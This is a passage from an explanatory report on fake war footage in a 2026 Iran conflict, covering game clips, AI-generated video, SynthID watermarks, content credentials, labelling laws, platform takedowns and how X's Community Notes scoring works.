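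Mohamed also found that AI fakes were still fairly rare in Sudanese feeds. People there began to suspect real recordings without seeing many fakes, which supports the view that the technology can do harm just by existing. The replies are weaker evidence than the survey because popular comments on X don't represent the Sudanese public.

### A general fall in trust

Factnameh describes the public mood in June 2025 as "hyper-cynicism", in which people suspect that even the truth is fiction. This is the impression of an organisation that regularly works with disputed clips, rather than a measurement of public opinion.

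Schiff and colleagues found that false denials generally left participants' trust in the media unchanged. But a single statement in a survey is unlikely to change an opinion of the news formed over a lifetime, and the experiments can't rule out a slow decline in trust over years of exposure. The survey question was also about trust in the media, and a person can keep trusting a newspaper while doubting every video from a stranger.

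Warnings about fakes might by themselves lower trust in real footage. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people's gaze depended on whether they thought a video was real, but not significantly on whether it was. The researchers conclude that people watch differently once they know videos can be fake, searching for anomalies that confirm their suspicion. This resembles what happened to Netanyahu's café video. However, the experiment measured where people looked, not how much they trusted real footage afterwards.

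Community Notes, the public corrections on X, can't settle the matter either. Brookings counted more than 5,000 that mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the 2026 war, a record for the platform. Some of them probably called real footage AI-generated, as the one on Netanyahu's outdoor video did.

### When scepticism is useful

More doubt is not necessarily bad, because a clip can deserve doubt even when the event it shows really happened. In June 2025, Israel's foreign minister posted a clip of a precise explosion at the gates of Tehran's Evin prison, and the BBC and Sky News reported it. Israel had bombed the prison, but Alimardani and Gregory conclude that the clip was probably AI-generated.

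Scepticism helps if people direct it mainly at fakes, but in experiments they do so only to a limited extent. In a test by Xue and colleagues, Americans rejected about 62% of the AI-generated videos and, judging by their overall score, about 37% of the real ones. Sarfraz and colleagues, who did not tell participants how many clips were fake, found an even smaller gap in rejection rates between Veo 3's clips and real ones.

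When real clips far outnumber fakes, most of the videos people reject as fake can be real, just as most of a detector's alarms can be false. If 200 of 1,000 war clips were AI-generated and the other 800 were real, viewers would reject 124 fakes and 296 real clips at the rates in the American test. About 70% of the rejected clips would be real.

Now suppose a warning makes viewers ten percentage points more likely to reject any clip. They would reject 20 more fakes, but also 80 more real clips. The warning would catch one extra fake for every real clip lost only if it raised the rejection rate four times as much for fakes as for real clips.

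The calculation probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary viewing. The experiments made people choose between "real" and "AI" without a caption or source, whereas someone scrolling through X can look for other reports or leave the question open. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. A person who wrongly doubts a distant explosion may come to no harm, but a Tehran resident who wrongly doubts an evacuation warning could die.

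Simon and Altay expect doubt to send people back to news organisations they trust. The people who attacked the Tehran photographs or the picture of the school in Minab did not respond that way. They were disputing images that established outlets had published. But these were vocal groups with strong views about the war, and quieter readers may have behaved as Simon and Altay expect.

Hagin suggests requiring stronger proof to call a government's video AI-generated than to say the same of a random TikTok clip. That standard would have protected the café video from being called AI-generated, but it could also have protected the Evin clip. In both cases, some of the best evidence came from older pictures of the same place. The shelves in the café matched a video from the year before, and the Evin clip contained still images of the gates from an article published in 2021.

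## Do watermarks and content credentials identify fakes?

Gamers who uploaded Arma clips to YouTube usually named the game in the title or description, or left a channel's logo in the video. But the title and description stay on the web page when someone downloads the video, and cropping removes the logo.

Some AI companies now add marks that are supposed to survive reposting. Google's watermark, SynthID, is a faint pattern in the pixels. Content credentials are a signed record stored with the file. In 2026, fact-checkers used SynthID to identify several fake pictures of the war with Iran. But platforms often fail to show the marks, so they mostly help people who run a check, and some generators add no mark at all.

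### How SynthID works

Google adds SynthID after a model makes a picture, so one system can mark the output of many models. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that makes small changes to the pixels and a decoder that gives a picture a score for whether those changes are present.

During training, software marks some pictures and leaves others alone, then alters both kinds at random, for example by cropping or compressing them. The networks learn to avoid two errors: missing a mark, and finding one in an unmarked picture. If *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and *τ* a random alteration, training tries to minimise the average of

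ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), while keeping *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*.

Here ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term covers marked pictures, where the right answer is +1, and the second covers unmarked ones, where it is −1. The last condition limits how different the marked picture may look from the original. Without that limit, a large visible stamp would make detection easy.

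Training includes cropping, so a pattern confined to one corner would often fail. The encoder does better with a pattern that the decoder can recover from whatever part of the picture is left.

The mark can also contain a short message, called a payload. SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to other companies, fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A payload can identify the company whose tool made the picture, which is useful when several companies share one watermarking system.

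### What cropping, compression and re-recording do to it

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations. They set the decoder to raise a false alarm on only 0.1% of unmarked pictures, even severely altered ones. It found the mark in 99.98% of altered pictures on average, while the best of seven rival watermarks was detected in 90.62%. Cropping, rotation and similar changes made almost no difference to SynthID-O, and neither did changes to picture quality, such as compression.

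People who pass off game clips often film a monitor with a phone, which tilts and blurs the picture, shifts its colours and compresses it again. The closest equivalent in the test combined several alterations at their strongest settings. SynthID-O still detected 98.06% of the watermarks, but the test used software to alter still images, so the figure may not hold for a shaky phone recording of a video.

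A watermark has a large advantage over an AI detector. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips with 20 AI-generated ones, only 28% of the detector's alarms were right. If all 20 clips had a SynthID mark and the decoder worked as well as it did in the test, it would find all 20 and raise about one false alarm, so about 95% of its alarms would be right. However, Google's own researchers ran the test, and people may compress a war video many times as they repost it, so the decoder may do worse in practice.

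Someone can also try to destroy the mark on purpose, for instance by having another AI model redraw the picture. Gowal and colleagues made sure SynthID could withstand weak versions of this attack, but they say perfect security is impossible. They try to make attacks slow and expensive. One way is to limit how often people can use the decoder, because an attacker with unlimited access could keep altering a picture until the decoder stopped finding the mark. These limits can also hinder journalists and researchers who have many pictures to check.

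Anyone can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google AI made it, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the same check was available in Google Search and Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* reports that the chipmaker Nvidia had already added SynthID to its tools and that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting it.

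### How content credentials work

A content credential is a record of how a file was made. It follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Tools that support the standard write the record when they save a file. The record might state which AI model generated a picture and on what date.

The tool then calculates a hash of the picture or video data. A hash is a short string of characters that is always the same for the same data, but changing one pixel gives a completely different string. The tool puts the hash in the record and signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's public certificate. If the signature is valid and a new hash of the data matches the stored one, nobody has changed the picture or the record since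 the tool signed them.

An editing program that supports C2PA keeps the old record as part of the file's history and adds a new one, which lists the edits and contains a new hash for the edited version. A journalist could then see that a photograph was taken on a phone, cropped in one program and brightened in another. The history has a gap wherever someone used a program that doesn't support the standard.

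If someone alters the picture but not the record, the hashes no longer match and checking software reports a problem. But if someone deletes the record, the software has nothing to check and the picture looks like any other. People often delete records by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that records can disappear when people upload and download files, and that resizing, changing the file format or taking a screenshot can also break them.

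Platforms cause the same problem when they process uploads. Compressing a video changes its data, so the old hash no longer matches, even if the platform keeps the record. To preserve the history, the platform has to add its own signed record.

A content credential is therefore nearly as easy to lose as the title of an Arma video. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its pictures alongside content credentials, so that some evidence would remain if the credentials were lost.

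| Mark | Where it is | How people usually lose it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title or description | The original web page | Downloading the video | Anyone who finds the original |
| Visible logo | The picture | Cropping | Any viewer |
| Content credentials | The file's metadata | Uploading the file or taking a screenshot | Anyone whose software or platform displays them |
| SynthID | The pixels | Deliberate removal or severe damage | Anyone with access to a matching decoder |

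### What a missing mark means

A mark can show that a file came from a particular tool, but a file without one isn't necessarily real. It might be a recording of a game, the output of a generator that adds no mark, or an AI-generated clip that has lost its mark. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

Missing marks would tell people more if nearly every generator added one. Suppose a share *p* of all clips are AI-generated, and a share *m* of those have a readable mark. Among the clips without a mark, the share that are AI-generated is

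*p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

If a fifth of clips are AI-generated and half of those have a mark, 11% of the unmarked clips are AI-generated. If 95% have a mark, the figure falls to about 1%. But people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so the marked share is probably lower for deliberate fakes than for AI-generated video in general. Even if every AI company marked all its video, a clip from the video game Arma would still have no mark.

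A detected watermark can also mislead. Google's tool reports that Google AI generated "all or part" of a picture, and OpenAI describes a match as a sign that its tools generated or exported the file. A real photograph sharpened with AI could therefore contain a watermark. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine picture of a bombing could make such a copy, spread it and point to the watermark as proof that the picture is fake. Gowal and colleagues also treat forged watermarks as a threat, and they make each mark depend on the picture so that people can't simply copy it onto another one.

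### Fakes that SynthID exposed

At the start of the 2026 war, the *Tehran Times* posted two satellite pictures on X, claiming they showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian strike. The post had over 950,000 views when DW checked it. The pictures actually showed the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, Summers (2026) ran the "after" picture through Google's tool, which found a SynthID watermark. BBC Verify got the same result.

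Fact-checkers had other evidence against the picture, including the matching parked vehicles and buildings that Summers noticed were missing from the "before" picture. The watermark added direct evidence that somebody had used a Google AI tool, but it couldn't show whether the base had been hit. Iran had attacked the base, and genuine satellite pictures showed damage, including to the white dome that appears in the fake.

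The watermark mattered more for the picture of a bloodstained schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria posted after the strike on the school in Minab, because a close-up of a bag has no skyline to geolocate and no weapon to identify. Eurovision News Spotlight reported that Mario Pérez Galindo, a fact-checker at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, used the SynthID detector to confirm that Google AI had made the picture. The news site IranWire describes a picture of a bloody schoolbag as the most prominent early image of the attack, and says the Iranian news agencies Fars and Tasnim also used AI-generated images. Here too, exposing the fake did not change the evidence for the attack.

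SynthID identified other fakes from the war. Summers found it in a picture of the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under rubble. In April, Full Fact found it in an aerial view of burning buildings (*Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*).

OpenAI's adoption of SynthID also helped fact-checkers within weeks. Before Iran's first match at the 2026 World Cup, people shared a picture of an Iranian footballer holding a pink schoolbag in memory of the children killed in Minab. According to Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI*, the watermark showed that OpenAI's tools had made it. The picture imitated a real tribute in March, when players held up schoolbags.

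All five fakes were still images, while most fake war footage is video. OpenAI's checking tool accepts images and, since July 2026, audio. Google adds SynthID to video, but these cases don't show how well the mark survives when people repost a clip repeatedly.

In each case, fact-checkers found the watermark by running a tool, but viewers who saw only the post had no label. Visible marks don't always stop people from sharing fakes either. DW found that an X user had shared a supposed satellite picture of burning oil fields in Qatar as real, with the Gemini logo still in the corner.

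Fact-checkers still need other methods when they find no watermark or credential. Full Fact concluded that another picture about the Minab attack was AI-generated after consulting the forensics expert Siwei Lyu and finding that the account that posted the earliest known copy had admitted using AI.

### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

Platforms could check for these marks automatically and show a label to everyone, and several have promised to do so. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published a test of those promises. Over three weeks, it posted AI-generated images and videos 516 times across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, or about 33%.

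Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the AI-generated videos that came from its own tool. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, which suggests poor cooperation between companies was only part of the problem. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

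Indicator ran a second test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. All the platforms except Instagram had improved since October.

How reliably posts were labelled varied widely with the tool that made the file, the device used to upload it and the platform. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. This suggests that labelling can work when a generator marks its output consistently and a platform checks for the mark.

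The Washington Post got a worse result in 2025, when it uploaded the same AI-generated video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, in a notice that PodcastVideos (2025) describes as buried. Most of the platforms removed or ignored the metadata.

Indicator did not test X, where many of the war fakes spread. X says it uses metadata from AI tools to help enforce its rule on war videos. The tests may also make labelling look easier than it is in a war, because Indicator posted files it had made itself, while a war fake may have passed through several accounts and a screen recorder before it reaches a platform.

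### Generators that leave no mark

In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding content credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai tool, even though Meta helps run the C2PA. Those files may still have contained a hidden watermark, which only a matching decoder could find.

Open-source models are a harder problem because someone who runs one on their own computer can leave out the step that adds a watermark. No company checks the result before it goes online.

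Even if a generator adds a mark, the public may have no way to read it. In August 2026, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detection tools from 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and Grok. Seven did not seem to have one. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

A fact-checker may therefore have to run an unidentified clip through several companies' tools. A negative result from Google's tool rules out very little if the clip could have come from the Chinese app Seedance or an open-source model.

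### Cameras that sign real footage

If most fakes have no readable mark, another approach is to mark real recordings. Google's Pixel 10 phone attaches content credentials to every photograph taken with its built-in camera app. Google (2025) says the system relies partly on a security chip in the phone. Secure hardware matters because anyone who copied a private key from the phone could sign a fake as though the phone had taken it.

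Google's approach separates files that come with proof of how they were made from files that don't, and it treats a video without such a record as unproven. Google explains that labelling only AI-generated material can lead people to assume that everything without a label is real.

For now, that group contains almost all war footage, since most phones don't sign what they record. Pixel phones could at first sign only photographs. Google announced signing for video on the Pixel 8 and later models around May 2026, almost three months after the war with Iran began, 9to5Google reported.

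Signed originals could have helped in some disputes over real pictures, such as Erfan Kouchari's photographs of Niloofar Square. A valid signature would have shown that the pictures came from a camera and had not been altered since. It might not have persuaded people determined to disbelieve the pictures, but editors could have checked it quickly.

A signature can't show that the scene in front of the camera was real. If someone uses a signing phone to film a monitor playing Arma 3, the phone can accurately record that its camera captured the video, and that signature could make the fake seem authentic. Signing can also fail to authenticate genuine evidence. The disputed video of the Quds Square bombing was a recording of a surveillance screen, so signing it would not have shown whether the original footage was authentic.

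The photographer's safety depends on what the record contains and who might get hold of it. A signature can leave out the photographer's name, but a time, a location or a device identifier could still help the authorities find a witness. The police could also use the evidence that makes a video useful to a court to prove that a particular phone filmed it. A manufacturer can reduce the risk by using a different certificate for each picture, so that nobody can link two files to the same phone, but this doesn't help if soldiers search the phone at a checkpoint.

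A photographer working openly for a news agency can probably use a signing camera with little extra danger. The risk is much greater for a Tehran resident who posts anonymously, or for someone filming a strike in Dubai, where the law restricts what people may publish. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps that let witnesses choose what information to include, but some witnesses may remove all of it, leaving their videos with no more proof attached than a fake has.

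### What the law requires

The European Union's main rule is Article 50 of its AI Act, whose transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read and make it detectable as artificial. In June, the Commission published a voluntary code that calls for companies to combine signed metadata with hidden watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

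Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Tests from earlier in the year therefore don't show how many older generators comply now that the deadline has passed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Material already circulating before 2 August needs no mark, according to Cobalt, another law firm, so old AI fakes can reappear in a new war without one.

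Article 50 also requires people and organisations that make deepfakes with AI to disclose that they used it, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. Someone who generates a fake video of a missile strike for fun may therefore not have to disclose it, though a media company must. A person who earns money from views on X would have a weaker claim to the exemption. Someone who only reposts another person's fake has not used AI to make it, so the requirement does not appear to cover them.

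California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August 2026, after *California Assembly Bill 853* postponed it from January. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a public detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio that their systems make. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also requires them to offer users a visible disclosure, but users can decline it, and anyone planning to pass off a video as real presumably will.

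The later bill adds duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must check whether the content they distribute contains provenance data in a widely used standard. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record. If platforms comply, the requirement to check for provenance data could fix some of the failures Indicator found.

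Neither law requires anyone to mark ordinary game footage. According to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the EU's definition of a deepfake covers content that AI has generated or manipulated. Arma 3 draws its battles from stored 3D models, so a recording of one falls outside that definition, however realistic it looks. Footage from a game that uses generative AI to create its pictures could be covered.

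California's Act is also limited to generative AI, and it exempts some games. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the exemption covers products that provide "exclusively non-user-generated" video games and similar entertainment. Arma 3 might not qualify because it has thousands of player-made mods, but the Act doesn't apply to conventional game engines anyway.

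## Which platform responses reduced the spread?

No platform response is known to have greatly reduced the total audience for false war footage, whether it came from games or AI. X's Community Notes have the best record with individual posts, because people usually share a post less once a note appears. But most proposed notes never appear, and the rest tend to appear after most people have seen the video. X also threatened to stop paying accounts that post undisclosed AI-generated war videos, but didn't mention game clips. Researchers saw little change in the weeks that followed.

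A response works if fewer people see a false video, a correction reaches them sooner, the same account stops posting fakes, or fewer people believe the video. A response can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. Removing a video stops people from watching it but doesn't inform those who have already seen it. A correction can inform people while the video keeps spreading. For example, according to EDMO, the *Tehran Times* left up its AI-generated "Doomsday in Tel Aviv" video even after X users had attached a note to it.

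### Taking videos down

Bohemia Interactive spent almost ten years asking platforms to remove videos that passed off Arma 3 footage as real war. Its spokesman, Pavel Křižka, called this "very ineffective" in the company's November 2022 statement. He said that for every video taken down, ten more went up each day, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Arma 3 studio says game footage is being used*. That ratio was a rough impression, and ten obscure uploads don't necessarily reach as many people as one viral clip, but a small studio can't know which clip will go viral next.

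Each request also took a lot of time and correspondence. When GamesIndustry.biz asked Křižka why other game companies can get leaked trailers removed so quickly, he said Bohemia faced too many videos, and that some were hard to object to because the uploader had named the game in the description. He thought studios whose games are difficult to modify might have an easier time, because using their original content in propaganda probably breaks the licence that players accept.

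Bohemia therefore turned to news agencies and fact-checkers, including AFP and Reuters, which could reach far more people. Once or twice a week, one of them would send Křižka a video and ask whether it came from Arma 3. Asking the developer speeds up a correction because it can recognise its own game even if nobody has found the original upload. This approach doesn't remove the video or prevent others from being posted. In October 2023, after people had passed off Arma clips as fighting between Israel and Hamas, Bohemia said the approach worked "somewhat effectively", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Arma 3 is being used to spread fake news*.

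Platforms can remove far more footage than a game studio can, but they often act late. Meta, for example, deleted the fake Ukraine streams of February 2022 only after Bloomberg asked about them.

X has had a similar problem with accounts that post AI-generated video. In *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined two groups of accounts that posted false, misleading and AI-generated material about the 2026 war. It collected data on 41 accounts, whose posts drew more than a billion views between 28 February and 27 March. X removed accounts throughout that month, but new ones joined and others changed their names.

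X could still have made a difference by removing the largest account sooner. "Times of Iran News" attracted about 40% of the 370 million views in one of the groups, or roughly 150 million. X removed it shortly after the month ended. Some of its audience would probably have moved to the other accounts, but the next most successful had only six posts with more than a million views, compared with 40 for Times of Iran News.

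The billion views include all the accounts' posts, not just their fakes. The most popular post in the larger group listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

### Fact-check labels

Before 2025, Meta relied mainly on independent fact-checkers to deal with false posts on Facebook and Instagram. When fact-checkers rated a post false, Meta added a label linking to their article and showed the post to fewer people. In January 2025, the company announced that it would end this programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. It kept its fact-checking partners in other countries at that time.

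On its *Community Notes* page, Meta now invites users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads to add context to misleading posts. Laprevotte (2026) reports in *Needs More Ratings* that only 6% of the notes people propose on Meta's platforms appear, and that Meta concluded the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

Fact-checks reduce belief in false claims. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites research that found this effect in several countries and found that it lasted. The paper also cites American surveys in which Republicans were less likely than Democrats to say that warning labels affected their trust in a post, and about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. A label that reads only "false" may therefore do little to persuade the people most inclined to believe the post. People seem to trust labels more when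 they explain the problem.

Those findings should apply to game clips, since a link to the original Arma video is a particularly clear explanation. Fact-checkers have less to show a sceptical reader when an AI-generated clip has no known original, so the reader may have to accept an expert's opinion or a detector's score.

Professional fact-checkers are often slow. During the 2022 American midterm elections, the median fact-check came out four days after the false story appeared, according to research cited by Laprevotte. Fact-checkers can be faster with a familiar Arma clip, but it may already have reached an audience of millions, as the B.Jr Gaming stream had.

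### How X decides which notes to show

Anyone who joins Community Notes can propose a note or rate other people's. Ratings of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" count as 1, 0.5 and 0. An early version showed a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful, so a large group with the same politics could push through a note that everyone else disliked. The current system selects notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful.

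Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, describe the model at its core. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the average tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how generous this rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, are positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026). The note's own term, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms.

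The software estimates all these numbers at once by looking for the values that best reproduce people's past ratings. It receives no data about anyone's politics. A note can appear if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Laprevotte, though it must also pass several other tests.

Suppose *μ* is 0.3, every rater is equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0), and raters belong to two camps with viewpoints of +0.8 and −0.8. Someone posts an Arma clip and claims it shows an enemy jet being destroyed. Note A links to the original game video, and both camps rate it helpful. Note B calls the poster a paid propagandist, and only one camp rates it helpful.

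| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's own term, *i*ₙ | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0 | 0.625 |
| Predicted rating from the +0.8 camp | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Predicted rating from the −0.8 camp | 0.3 + 0.7 + 0 = 1 | 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Can it appear? | Yes | No |

Note B would not appear even if 90 of its 100 raters belonged to the friendly camp and all 90 called it helpful, because the model would attribute their support to a shared viewpoint. It would have appeared under the old 84% rule.

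The example leaves out a safeguard against small samples. X's software treats each note as though it already had about nine ratings that added nothing to its score. If a note has *k* real ratings, and their average support is *s* after subtracting the other terms, its score is approximately

*i*ₙ = *sk* / (*k* + 9).

Note A has an average support of 0.7. With five ratings, its score is 0.25, so it can't appear. Its score reaches 0.40 with 12 ratings. A note with an average support of 0.5 needs 36 ratings to reach the same score.

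Many good notes never get that far. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed the model's other main tests but whose scores were too low. About a third had enough average support and lacked only enough ratings. Among the older notes in this group, 69% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first three days. A note on an obscure copy of a war video could easily stop receiving ratings too.

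Rival groups can also exploit the need for agreement. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. An army's supporters might have a reason to try this when a note identifies footage of their side's victory as coming from a video game.

### What notes do to a false post

Notes seem to reduce sharing substantially once they appear. Laprevotte cites studies in which reposts fell by 45% to 62%. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) reports that an earlier study conducted on the platform found a reduction of up to 34%. Notes also make people more likely to delete their own misleading posts.

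The evidence on overall spread is less encouraging. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one group of researchers found a 61% reduction in the spread of posts with notes, but in a later analysis found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Delay could explain much of the difference, because a note can greatly reduce sharing after it appears and still have little effect on the total spread of a post that has already gone viral.

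Laprevotte says notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, and cites research that about 80% of a post's engagement has happened by the time a note becomes visible. If a note cuts the remaining 20% by 45% to 62%, it reduces total engagement by only 9% to 12%. If the same note appeared when half the engagement was still to come, it would reduce the total by 23% to 31%.

Only 9% of proposed notes appear, and another study cited by Laprevotte found that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never show any. Some proposed notes should be rejected, including those that wrongly call real footage AI-generated. A lower threshold for showing notes would correct more fakes but might also discredit more genuine video.

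X has tried to make the system faster. After complaints about delays, it announced a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment published by Meta's Oversight Board (2025). Laprevotte proposes another method, which compares the support for a new note with the support that earlier successful notes had. In a test on 857,256 notes, it would have shown 35,945 that X did not. But for notes that both methods approved, Laprevotte's typically saved less than an hour.

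The 2026 Iran war put more pressure on the volunteers behind X's Community Notes. About 1.5% of notes mentioned AI-generated content during the 2024 American election campaign, compared with 7% to 8% in the two months before Brookings' analysis of the war. Meanwhile, the share of all notes that raters found helpful declined. That could be due to a shortage of raters or to a growing number of poor notes, especially since July 2025, when X began letting people use AI to write notes.

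Notes on game clips have usually been right that the fighting was not real, even when they came too late to stop a clip from spreading, as in October 2023, or named the wrong game, as in February 2026.

Volunteers may find an AI-generated clip harder to debunk than game footage because they may have no original to link to. Raters who disagree about the war can still open an old YouTube video and see that it shows the same jets as the clip, but they may find it harder to agree on whether a wall looks too smooth to be real. Nobody has compared how often notes on game footage and notes on AI-generated video succeed.

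#### Whether people stop posting fakes

A note doesn't seem to make the user it corrects more careful. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction. It compared posts whose proposed notes appeared with similar posts whose proposed notes did not.

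After their first correction, accounts posted about as much as before, relative to the comparison group (estimated change −0.1%, 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). There was also no significant overall change in how many posts were misleading, as classified by an AI model. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading posts before the correction published 10.2% more posts afterwards. The number of misleading posts they published may also have risen by about 8%, though the evidence is weaker.

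About 36% of the corrected accounts had notes on at least two posts, and they accounted for 76% of all the corrections. These results suggest that correcting individual posts does little to discourage people who are corrected repeatedly, and they don't seem to lose their followers either. The results cover every subject, so accounts that specialise in war video may behave differently.

#### Whether people believe the correction

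Notes do better at changing belief. In an experiment by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw misleading posts with notes were less likely to agree with the false claims than people who saw the same posts without them. The effect was about as large as in recent large studies of professional fact-checks. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes another experiment in which notes helped people identify misleading posts. Americans with different political views also trusted the notes more than labels that said only that fact-checkers had reviewed the post.

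None of these experiments focused on war video. The results probably apply best to viewers with no strong loyalty to either side. They are weaker evidence about someone who knows a clip is fake and shares it anyway, like the user who defended the AI-generated clip of a strike on Tel Aviv as a reflection of Gaza's suffering.

### X's rule on AI war videos

On 3 March 2026, X changed its rules for Creator Revenue Sharing, the programme through which it paid users for popular posts. Anyone who posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was AI-generated would lose payments for 90 days. A second violation would remove them from the programme permanently. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the company would find violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signals from AI tools, according to 404 Media (2026).

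The rule punishes the account without removing the video. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) noted that it applied only to creators in the payment programme. Tress, in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, noted that Bier had not mentioned AI-generated photographs or any limit on how widely X would show the fakes. Bier also did not explain what counts as disclosure, so a creator might be able to put it where few viewers would look, as YouTube gamers do when they mention Arma at the bottom of a description.

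Enforcement also depends on metadata, which people can strip from a file, and on Community Notes, though most proposed notes never appear. An account could therefore break the rule repeatedly without X noticing.

#### Do game clips escape?

The 90-day suspension doesn't appear to apply to game clips, because Bier's announcement covered only AI-generated video. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* raised the question at the time, using a video captioned as an Iranian plane attacking an American ship. The video came from a game, had more than seven million views and had fooled Texas governor Greg Abbott, who later deleted his post. X didn't answer Gizmodo's questions.

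In October 2023, Elon Musk announced a separate rule that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn money. It covers game clips and old footage as well as AI video, but applies only to the post with the note. The possible penalty for passing off an Arma clip is therefore smaller than for an AI-generated clip, where the poster can lose the income from every post for three months.

The rule gives fakers a reason to switch to game clips or old footage of explosions to avoid the larger penalty, but no evidence shows that people have done this.

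### What a fake earns

Timothy Graham told BBC Verify that videos earn an estimated $8 to $12 per million views by verified users, or $80 to $120 for ten million. The estimate excludes views by unverified users, so a fake with ten million views in total would probably earn less. At these rates, even a very successful video earns little, so a business has to depend on posting many.

In an example Bier gave, X found one man in Pakistan running 31 hacked accounts that posted AI-generated war videos. Many of the accounts had been renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. X also removed accounts run from Pakistan that posed as women in the Israeli army.

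The larger of ISD's two networks had 772 million views in its first month. If every viewer had been verified and every account had qualified for payment, the network would have earned about $6,200 to $9,300 at Graham's rates, or roughly $270 to $400 for each of its 23 accounts. The real figure would be lower, since many viewers aren't verified and some of the accounts hadn't bought the necessary subscription. ISD couldn't determine whether the networks were run for money or political influence.

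Graham's estimate may be too low for some creators. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters* (Roytburg, 2026) profiled Robby Lefkowitz, who posts provocative opinions and earns $3,000 to $10,000 from X in a typical month. To earn even $3,000 at Graham's rates, he would need 250 to 375 million views from verified users every month. X has not published its rates, and they may vary widely between creators.

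The same uncertainty applies to how much the March penalty costs an account. At Graham's rates, an account with only the five million views needed to qualify would lose at most $40 to $60 during a 90-day suspension. Someone like Lefkowitz could lose $9,000 to $30,000.

People also earned money from game clips before AI-generated video was common. In October 2023, Summers found Facebook accounts that posted Arma footage as fighting between Israel and Hamas and asked viewers for "stars", donations that creators can exchange for cash. Some of the videos he found on social media had tens of millions of views. X's rule doesn't cover Facebook, and neither Meta nor TikTok answered when BBC Verify asked whether they would adopt a similar rule.

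### What happened after the rule

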